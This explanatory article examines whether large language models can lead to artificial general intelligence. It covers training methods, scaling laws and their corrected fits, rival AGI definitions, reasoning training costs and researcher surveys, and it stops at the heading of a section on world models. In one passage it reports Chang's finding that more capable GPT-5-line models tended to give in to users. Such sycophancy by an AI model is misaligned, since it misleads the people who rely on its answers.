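# Large language models, other architectures and non-linear paths to artificial general intelligence

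## What counts as a language model, an architecture and general intelligence

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further on images, human feedback and tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI that matches people across the range of cognitive work, and several companies say their purpose is to build it. Researchers disagree on whether LLMs will lead to AGI. Some expect current methods to be enough with more computing power, while others expect LLMs to need additional memory, tools or training. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best known of those who think machines will have to learn in a different way. Researchers also disagree on whether progress will stay steady, level off or jump.

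People in this dispute often agree on what a system can do but reach opposite conclusions because they define "language model", "architecture" and especially "AGI" differently.

### How developers build a language model

The raw material is text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand. Given a stretch of tokens, the network puts out a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Training compares those probabilities with the token that really came next, and then shifts the network's weights (the billions of adjustable numbers inside it) so that the real token becomes slightly more probable. The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the real token. After "The capital of France is", a network that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of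 about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. Over a text of N tokens, developers minimise the average:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before i)

The right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. This is why researchers call the method self-supervised, and it means that almost any text can be used. This broad first stage of training is called pretraining. To predict well across trillions of tokens, a network has to learn grammar, many facts, and some of the regularities behind the text, such as how a sum comes out or how an argument continues. Much of the debate is about how much a network can learn this way.

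The network is nearly always a transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer first performs an operation called attention, which measures how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes information from the most relevant ones into the current token's list. In "the dog chased the ball until it burst", attention can add information from "ball" to the list for "it". A small ordinary network then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats both steps. LeCun, writing for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, describes the transformer as a stack of associative memories that compare inputs with each other.

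After pretraining, a model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers, and then on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which one they prefer. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) then makes the LLM more likely to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Since about 2024, a further stage called reasoning training has grown in importance. The model writes out long intermediate steps on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. A program checks the result, and reinforcement learning makes the steps that led to correct results more probable. Because this stage rewards correct results instead of imitation of human text, the model can learn methods that nobody demonstrated.

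Users interact with the model through a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. The harness sends the model text, runs any command the model writes, such as a web search or a piece of code, then adds the result to the text and repeats the process. In most products, memory is also text, consisting of notes and retrieved documents that the harness adds to the model's context window, the text it can process at once. The model's weights do not change during this process.

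### Architecture, objective and paradigm

The architecture is the structure of the network, such as the transformer. The training objective is the quantity that training improves, such as the accuracy of next-token prediction. A paradigm consists of the architecture, the objective, the data and the way people use the trained network. The architecture can vary independently of the objective and data. For example, a transformer can learn from video or protein sequences, and networks with other architectures can learn to predict text.

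"LLMs will never reach AGI" can mean at least three things. The speaker may doubt that scaling up the present set-up will be enough. They may doubt the training objective, in which case a transformer trained differently might still succeed. Or they may doubt the transformer, in which case a language model of another design might. These objections call for different remedies, but it is often unclear from the terms used in the debate which one a speaker means. At Davos in January 2026, according to The Indian Express' *‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun calls AGI overrated*, LeCun observed that a 17-year-old can drive within about ten hours while self-driving systems have had millions of hours of data, and concluded that "the basic architecture is not there". Yet his complaint was mostly about what such systems learn from and what they predict, so in the terms used here he was faulting the paradigm.

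### Three claims about LLMs and AGI

The statement that LLMs will reach AGI, together with its main rival, breaks up into three claims:

- (a) The same recipe with more computation is enough.
- (b) An LLM extended by reinforcement learning, memory and tools is enough.
- (c) AGI needs a system with a different learning principle.

Anyone who accepts (a) should also accept (b), since the extensions do no harm. Claim (c) contradicts (b). But a person can consistently deny (a) and accept (b), as some researchers do, including Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford. In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2026), Chang agrees with LeCun that today's models only complete patterns, fast and without deliberate control, but rejects the conclusion that they are a dead end. He thinks the model's store of patterns is necessary but needs a layer on top that selects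 the right patterns for a task, checks whether the written reasoning supports the answer, keeps track of earlier commitments, and decides when to assert, revise or refuse.

Part of Chang's evidence is that a little context easily redirects a model. After two worked examples in which the minus sign meant addition, every frontier model he tested changed its answer to "8 − 3" from 5 to 11. He also reports that the more capable models in the GPT-5 line tended more to give in to users, and he takes this as a sign that more reasoning training will not supply the missing control. The first result does show that one can steer the stored patterns from outside. The second is weaker support, because better training might fix a fault that persisted through one company's training as easily as a new layer would. In his version of (b), Chang expects little from reinforcement learning and much more from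 memory and checking. LeCun denies both (a) and (b). At Davos he ruled out reaching human-level intelligence by "scaling up or refining the current paradigm".

The meaning of "the same recipe" has changed over time. In 2020 it meant pretraining, and reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning would have counted as an extension; by 2026 that training is an ordinary part of the recipe. As a result, someone who said in 2022 that scaling was enough and someone who said it was not can both cite the same reasoning model as proof. Claim (c) is that AGI requires another learning principle. A researcher may work on such a principle because they think it would lead to AGI sooner or more cheaply, without believing (c).

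A reasonable way to distinguish (b) from (c) is to ask where the system's competence comes from. If most of it comes from predicting text, and the additions don't change that, the system is an extended LLM. If the system learns mainly from a different kind of signal, its success would be evidence for (c).

A transformer trained only on video is not a language model. If it splits video into tokens and predicts them one after another, it learns in the same way as an LLM but from different data. Its success would be evidence against the view that next-token prediction is what limits LLMs, but would leave open whether text alone could have done as much. A network could instead predict an abstract description of the hidden parts of a scene, without trying to produce the pixels. V-JEPA 2, a system from June 2025 that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* gives as an example of LeCun's approach, learns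 in this way. It also uses transformers, but its objective is new, so it falls under (c).

An LLM whose weights change while it works is harder to classify. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) describe long context windows and document retrieval as "contortions" that hide the lack of long-term memory. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a small module of extra weights, attached to the main network, that keeps adjusting with experience. If that module learns in the usual way, from prediction errors and rewards, the system is an LLM whose training never stops, and it belongs under (b). But lasting learning may require a new rule for what to store and how to protect old skills. The more the system's learning depends on such a rule, the closer the system comes to (c), with no sharp boundary between the two.

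Another system joins an LLM to a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The model proposes a proof and tries again if the checker rejects it. Developers can also use the checker's verdict as the reward in reasoning training. The checker does not learn, and the model learns by familiar methods, so this is (b). Critics of LLMs may still claim some of the credit. Marcus, in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, argues that trustworthy AI needs both neural networks and classical symbolic AI, and a proof checker is purely symbolic. If this pairing succeeded, it would support the extended system but leave the model on its own unproven. It would meet only some of Marcus's requirements, because he also wants explicit, structured knowledge of time, space, causes and people, which a checker lacks.

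### Rival definitions of AGI

Whether any of the three claims is true depends on how general intelligence is defined. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) sorts the proposed definitions by which tasks count and whether the AI must already be able to do them or only be able to learn them.

OpenAI's charter, which Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI by performance at paid work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's wording varies. Its page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work, and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps AGI in the mission without defining it. The charter's definition usefully tracks something that matters to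 everyone with a job, but it is hard to apply. Goldfeder and colleagues object that an evaluator would need an ever-growing set of tasks. Which work counts as economically valuable also changes, because work that machines take over tends to lose its market value while people turn to other work.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, has a deeper objection. Skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, because developers can buy skill with enough training data. The foundation defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. Imagine two chess programs of equal strength, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. By the charter's standard they are equals; by Chollet's, the first is far more intelligent. His formal definition measures how efficiently a system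 acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. Written loosely as a ratio:

intelligence ≈ difficulty of the generalisation ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The foundation's puzzles therefore avoid language and cultural knowledge, and rely only on concepts that people are born with or learn very early. The two standards can give very different results. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every environment in the third version of the test, on which frontier systems scored below 1% in March 2026. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of such definitions, warns that performance standards can be so loose that existing systems pass, while the ARC standard may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. An employer or a government that wants to know how AI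 will affect the labour market also has little reason to care how many examples a system needed to learn a task.

Hendrycks and colleagues took a third route, through the psychology of human intelligence. Their AGI can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this they borrowed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists distilled from about a century of statistical work on ability tests, and split cognition into ten domains worth ten points each. A score of 100 signifies AGI. They graded two OpenAI models:

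| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score drew immediate criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asked whether a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent, however high its other scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) attributes the problem to the arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one domain hide a complete absence in another. With a geometric mean of the ten scores, GPT-5 gets zero. Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded most of this. They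 wrote that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommended reporting the whole profile. The criticism therefore applies much more to the total than to the method. A larger limitation is the definition's scope, which excludes physical skill and any prediction of which jobs AI could take over.

LeCun rejects the term itself. "Humans are extremely specialised", he said in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*; people seem general to themselves because they can imagine only problems they can understand. Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as an example. Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human player in history, but ordinary programs beat him easily, so he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,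 replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem rules out a universal learner but not a broadly competent one, so it proves less than they need. Most of the problems it averages over are noise, in which past data carry no information about future data. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, had argued with colleagues in 2023 that real problems share a great deal of structure, so one method that favors simple patterns can do well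 on very many of them.

The paper proposes replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything they do and can also learn useful tasks beyond human reach. It is measured by how fast it learns. As the paper acknowledges, this is close to Chollet's definition, though it sets a higher standard and drops the word "general". The paper doesn't specify what makes a task useful, so nobody can settle which tasks to test. LeCun still predicts that LLMs will fall short of "human-level intelligence", a term that needs a definition as much as AGI does.

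### Wilson and LeCun, July 2026

Wilson and LeCun argued over this on X in the summer of 2026. Replying to a post by Wilson on July 4, LeCun (2026) wrote that the "G in AGI is nonsense" and listed what AI still lacked: fully self-driving cars, cars that learn to drive in a few hours as a teenager does, domestic robots that can do what a ten-year-old does when first asked, and robots nearly as smart as a house cat.

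One can accept all of LeCun's examples and still disagree about what they show. The teenage driver bears closely on the ARC Prize Foundation's view of AGI, because the gap between a few hours of practice and millions is a difference in learning efficiency. Under OpenAI's charter, the length of training is irrelevant, and a car that drives as well as a paid driver counts in full. The lack of a household robot does count against a claim of AGI under the charter, to the extent that cooking, cleaning and care are paid work. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skill, so the robot's clumsiness is irrelevant to their definition and the cat example mostly is too, though poor planning or vision in the same robot would still lower the score. Wilson has elsewhere used "AGI" in a more modest sense than any of these, for models that are good at many real-world problems at once. A model could meet that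 standard without being able to load a dishwasher, so LeCun's examples hardly bear on it.

Published assessments of the systems of 2026 differ in the same way. Johnson reported for the University of California San Diego that four of its academics had argued in *Nature* that AGI has already arrived. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* instead uses a Google DeepMind scale that covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, and notes that DeepMind's researchers rate current systems as "emerging" AGI, one level below "competent".

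The choice of definition can also move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The difference in definition does not explain all of that 69-year gap, because full automation also requires workplaces to adopt the machines, and the wording of a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Forecasters would still disagree if they shared a definition. Sarma and colleagues found that even co-workers who share a professional background and have the same evidence often disagree widely about when AGI will come.

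## The argument that scaling is enough

Claim (a), that the same recipe with more computation will produce AGI, depends on four premises:

1. A model's error falls predictably as developers add computation, data and parameters.
2. Lower error brings broader ability.
3. AGI needs no ability that the training signals cannot teach.
4. Computation and data can grow far enough.

If any of these four claims is false, the argument fails. Only the first is supported by a formula. People who cite "scaling laws", the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or computation, often write as if those formulas also covered the other three.

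### How error falls with scale

The error in question is the loss, the average penalty for a model's guesses about the next token. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a single formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss, N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with a network of unlimited size and unlimited training text. It is above zero because some text can't be predicted with certainty, such as how a stranger will finish the sentence "My favourite colour is". A/N^α is the extra loss due to the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training text. A and B set how large these extra losses are,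 and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The team then built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so ten times the parameters and ten times the text cost a hundred times the computation. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

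| Model | Computation | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1 | 0.084 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times both | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| A hundred times both | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The 1.69 is the same in every row, so only the rest of the loss can fall. The first hundredfold increase in compute halves that part from 0.247 to 0.124, and the next halves it again. Both optimists and sceptics can cite the formula, because it has no point at which progress stops but each halving takes a hundred times as much compute as the one before.

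Developers use such formulas mainly to divide a computing budget between network size and training text, and they have made serious mistakes with them before. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that most extra computation should go into larger networks. On their figures, ten times the computation called for a network 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about 3.2 times. To compare the two rules, they used equal amounts of computation to train a model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to Kaplan's recommendation, and one of 2.80 billion, close to their own. The smaller model did better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the mistake to extrapolating from the early part of training runs. It also notes that flagship models of the time, such as GPT-3, were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter,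 when about 20 would have been best.

The 2022 formula also had errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results by reading the colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. Rounding caused part of the difference from the original values, because writing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% at a typical amount of text. The original fitting program had also stopped too early. Margins of error as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

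With the corrected constants, the loss in the worked example is 1.97, and increasing both tenfold lowers it to 1.89. The removable part still falls by slightly more than half, so the main lesson holds, but the estimated floor changes. Under the corrected formula, no model can reach a loss of 1.82, yet the original formula gives 1.81 for the larger model. A fit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) that used only the smaller runs put the floor even higher, at about 1.91. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) discusses this kind of problem as the "Rashomon effect", statisticians' term for quite different models fitting the same data about equally well.

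The Chinchilla formula also predicts large training runs poorly when it is fitted to small ones, and its predictions get worse as the gap in computation grows, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026). So the evidence for the first premise is good on the direction and rough rate of improvement, but poor on where the curve ends. The original and corrected fits disagree on whether Chinchilla had 0.25 or 0.16 of removable error left, which matters to anyone who thinks that intelligence depends on removing the last bit of that error.

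### From lower error to broader ability

A model with a loss of 1.94 gives the real next token a probability of about 14%, on a geometric average, and a model with a loss of 1.81 gives it about 16%. It's not obvious why that improvement is worth paying a hundred times more.

In practice, small differences in loss have accompanied large differences in skill. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, but divided it better between model size and training text, and had a lower loss. On a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Competitive forecasters had expected the best system to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, which may have included more of the test material from some language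 benchmarks, but they thought this less of a problem for the exam questions.

Still, no formula predicts a model's skills from its loss, because loss is an average over all tokens, and very few of them determine whether an argument is sound or a program runs. A model can lower its loss by learning football results or the spelling of surnames, so two models with the same loss can be good at different things.

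The other reason is that real tasks involve many steps in sequence. If a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. Smooth progress on single steps can therefore go unnoticed in whole tasks for years and then look like a sudden new ability. Someone who knew the loss curve perfectly would still have trouble predicting when that ability would appear.

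Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered a rule of thumb in 2025: a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The Computing Community Consortium, a US body of computing researchers, quotes him in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025). On this rule, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, though the rule doesn't define how to measure it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) leave open how abilities grow with computation. They write that progress will be slow if the growth is only logarithmic and exponential if it is proportional. They find that scaling laws have predicted abilities well over limited ranges, but cite cases where simple ones failed.

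*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) accepts the power laws but disputes the inference from them to intelligence. It argues that existing benchmarks don't test everything general intelligence requires, so rising scores cannot show that a model has it. This is correct but only slightly weakens the second premise, since lower loss has repeatedly brought broader ability. There is much less evidence that lower loss brings every ability AGI needs.

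### What the training signals can teach

Much of the confidence that scaling will be enough comes from Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* describes a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into programs, which helped for a while, but then simpler programs that used far more computation for search and learning overtook them. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives a 1970s example of the approach that lost out. Researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out whatever the doctors knew but could not put into words.

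This is a strong argument against building in human knowledge by hand, which is a problem for anyone who wants to add explicit rules to neural networks. It supports LLMs in particular less strongly, because a network that learns from video or a robot that learns by trial and error also uses general methods that improve with computation. Sutton himself thinks LLMs are the wrong approach because they learn from what people have written, not from the results of their own actions.

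Shortly after the release of GPT-3, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made the case for language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), arguing that learning to predict text should lead to thinking. A small network reduces its loss by learning which words are common, then grammar, then which facts go together. After that, only understanding would help it correct its remaining mistakes. For example, to predict the last line of a court judgment better than chance, a model must in some way weigh the facts of the case. If training keeps pushing the loss down, and the network is large enough to hold the necessary machinery, learning to reason is the easiest way left for it to improve.

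The weak point in Branwen's argument is that training rewards such insights very rarely. They affect a tiny share of tokens, and for a long time a network may improve more easily by memorising more trivia. The argument also applies only to abilities that help with prediction. Lasting memory of new experience does not help with prediction as long as developers freeze the weights at release. Consistent with this, Hendrycks and colleagues still gave GPT-5 a zero for storing long-term memories.

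Reasoning training widens what a model can learn, but developers need some way to tell which results are correct. Belova, Kansal and colleagues argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) that LLMs reason with real depth only in fields like mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out rigorous concepts and rules. For medicine or law, they propose first writing down such concepts and rules, for example as maps of how diseases, drugs and symptoms relate, and then training small specialised models on problems generated from them. Defenders of scaling can answer that developers also train models to grade open-ended work, and that skill gained on checkable problems may carry over to others. How far it carries over is one of the main questions in judging the third premise, and neither side has a formula for it.

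Some leaders of AI companies are confident anyway. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he still held the "big blob of compute" hypothesis he had written down in 2017. Under this hypothesis, clever new methods matter little compared with the amount of computation, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training and an objective that keeps working at larger scale. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that the company was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected it to reach AGI within a couple of years, though with abilities that would still be uneven. DeepMind researchers had already written in 2022 that a broadly capable agent "can be obtained by scaling data, compute and parameters". *Position* (2026), which quotes them, describes scaling as effective but with shrinking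 returns, and presents systems of several cooperating agents as more promising.

Other industry leaders expect to need more than scaling. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that Demis Hassabis still saw several abilities missing, including learning from a few examples, continuous learning, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He also sets a high bar for AGI, requiring it to have all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. In March 2026 Altman said he would bet that there was another architecture to find that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer had improved on LSTMs, the networks used for text before it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission that scaling will not lead to AGI.

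Altman's remark doesn't quite imply that AGI is impossible without a better architecture, since one can expect such an architecture to exist, and want to find it, without thinking it necessary. The remark is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of claim (a), in which the recipe stays the same. The history of scaling already includes one large change of architecture, and Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that new paradigms have kept scaling going when an old one stopped turning computation into results. If that is right, a forecaster might extrapolate correctly from today's trends even if today's recipe falls short.

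### Whether computation and text can keep growing

According to Genewein and colleagues, over the last decade the computation that a dollar buys has risen about 1.5-fold a year and investment in hardware about 2.5-fold. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Algorithms have also improved, so that each year developers need about a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same result. Together, the gains from hardware, investment and algorithms multiply "effective" computation about tenfold a year. The hundredfold increase that halves the removable error takes a little over three years at fourfold annual growth and two years at tenfold.

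On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of the tenfold figure comes from better algorithms. Most of these were small changes to existing methods, so anyone who uses the figure to defend claim (a) is already relying on research as well as scale.

Investment is the part of scaling most certain to slow down. Spending that rises 2.5-fold a year would be almost 10,000 times today's level after ten years, which no economy could pay for. Belova and colleagues add limits that would arrive sooner, such as overloaded local power grids and the water that data centres use. Genewein and colleagues answer that even if investment stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed task about fourfold a year. A task that needs a billion dollars of computing today would need about 250,000 dollars' worth in six years. This would make existing abilities cheap, but whether it also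 produces new ones depends on how developers use the savings.

#### The supply of text

By the Chinchilla rule, a hundredfold increase in computation needs ten times as much text. Meta reportedly trained Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens (*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, 2024), more than ten times what the rule recommends for a model of that size. Companies exceed the recommended amount because the rule minimises the loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, and a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. At Llama 3's ratio of text to model size, a hundredfold increase in computation would require 150 trillion tokens, and another would require 1,500 trillion.

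Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a plausible range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032. By these estimates, there is enough public text for roughly one more hundredfold step from Llama 3, but probably not for two.

Developers can repeat text, add images, video and private documents, or have models write new training material. Belova and colleagues are doubtful about the last option. A model trained on another model's unfiltered output tends to lose rare patterns and copy that model's mistakes, which researchers call model collapse. The results are better when the material can be checked independently, for example by a proof checker in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues think that models may get past the shortage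 fairly smoothly by learning from their own attempts at tasks, in simulations and in the real world, but they consider it equally possible that the current paradigm will reach its limits by the end of the decade. If learning from attempts does work, most new information will come from the results of the models' own actions. The supply of human text would then no longer set the limit, and the term B/D^β, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to human text, would no longer apply.

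#### The slowdown of 2024

In November 2024 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off; he later spoke of a return to an "age of research". In episode 29 of the IBM podcast *Mixture of Experts*, from the same period, Kate Soule of IBM said that developers were running out of data worth training on and were shifting computation to when a model answers. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

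The formula predicts shrinking gains. If each hundredfold increase removes half of what is left, the next one removes only half as much as the last. The reports described how good the models seemed in use, not their measured loss, so they are better evidence about whether the remaining reduction in loss was worth its price than about whether loss had stopped following the formula. Marcus goes further, and R&D World reports his view that scaling laws are observations, like Moore's law about the number of transistors on a chip, and that this one has already begun to fade. He is right that they are only observations, but the slowdown did not remain a reason to stop pretraining. In 2026 Brockman described a new pretraining run, code-named Spud, as the result of about two years of research, and said that a better pretrained model makes every later stage easier because it needs fewer mistakes to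 learn from. Transformer found little hard evidence in 2026 that scaling was about to stop working.

#### Reasoning training and computation at time of use

By then companies had also found other uses for computation. When OpenAI presented o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of accuracy on a mathematics contest. Accuracy rose with the amount of reinforcement learning in one chart and with the amount of computation the model used while answering in the other. Both lines were roughly straight on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points.

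In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord compared the slopes of the charts and concluded that the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in reinforcement learning as in computation at time of use. If a hundred times more computation per answer gives a certain improvement, reinforcement learning must grow about ten-thousandfold to match it. While reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the total cost, a company could multiply it by a thousand with little effect on the total. Once it costs as much as pretraining, each further tenfold increase multiplies an already very large cost by ten. Ord estimated that scaling reinforcement learning up again by the same factor as companies already had would take about five times the electricity that the world generates. Better chips and algorithms would reduce that figure, but they would have to reduce it enormously to make such an increase practical.

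Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues studied the scaling of reinforcement learning more systematically in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. In their runs, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening toward a ceiling. They could predict the later part of a long run from its beginning, and similar predictability had made pretraining attractive to investors. Some changes of method only made the model reach the ceiling sooner, while others raised the ceiling. The curve flattens partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. But when a method levels off well below that, more computation won't help, and researchers have to improve the method or find harder and more varied problems.

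Amodei said in the February 2026 interview that Anthropic was seeing the same steady gains from reinforcement learning as it had from pretraining, across a wide variety of tasks and not only in mathematics contests. The mathematical results that AI produced later that year are further evidence that reasoning models had not reached a general limit.

Spending more computation on each answer has a different drawback, which is that a company pays for long reasoning every time someone asks a question, whereas it pays for training once. Belova and colleagues write that most energy use shifted from training to everyday operation as models became high-traffic products, and that reasoning models make this worse by increasing the computation per query by orders of magnitude. However, Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to thirteenfold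 a year. If the price falls tenfold a year, a method that is a thousand times too expensive for ordinary use becomes affordable in three years. The expense is therefore a more serious problem for a company's accounts in any given year than for whether AGI is reachable.

These results make the fourth premise more plausible than it looked in late 2024, but only in a revised form. Pretraining on human text alone probably cannot be scaled up a hundredfold many more times. A mixture of pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can still grow, by an amount that depends on the supply of good problems as well as on chips and electricity. Someone who counts that mixture as "the same recipe" can still defend claim (a), although by what the phrase meant in 2020 they would be defending (b).

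### What researchers said in the AAAI survey

Sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, conducted for a study of the field's future (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research. About a fifth were students. The survey found that 76% judged "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

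The question tests only claim (a). Chang accepts (b) and LeCun rejects it, but both could have answered "unlikely". The phrase "current AI approaches" also covers more than language models, and respondents had to decide for themselves whether it included reasoning training, which was only months old during the study. Press reports described the question more narrowly. TechSpot said it was about "adding more computing power and data to current AI models", and Futurism's *Tip the Scales* presented the answer as a rejection of the industry's habit of buying more hardware.

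In the same survey, 61.8% of those who took the questions on reasoning estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. This suggests that many of them thought symbolic techniques were missing and wanted to add them to neural networks rather than replace the networks. However, respondents could choose which topics to answer. About 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% took those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% may also describe a smaller and more interested group than the full 475.

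The make-up of the sample also affects the result. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University pointed out in Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies that pursue them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found a similar divide in interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, where academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff of the leading AI companies. A survey that drew mostly on company researchers might well have produced a lower figure than 76%. It's hard to say which group to trust more, because company researchers see unreleased results but also have careers, and often shares, that depend on scaling.

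More recent publications don't update the 76% figure. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses from AI researchers, but these were collected in June and July 2024. The paper is mainly about risks and benefits, and on scaling it only quotes the AAAI result. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That doesn't show whether they doubt scaling, since a researcher could favour this because they expect scaling to work. The 76% therefore still measures what a mostly academic group believed around the turn of 2025, before most of the evidence on reasoning training was available.

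## The argument that AI must learn a model of the physical world

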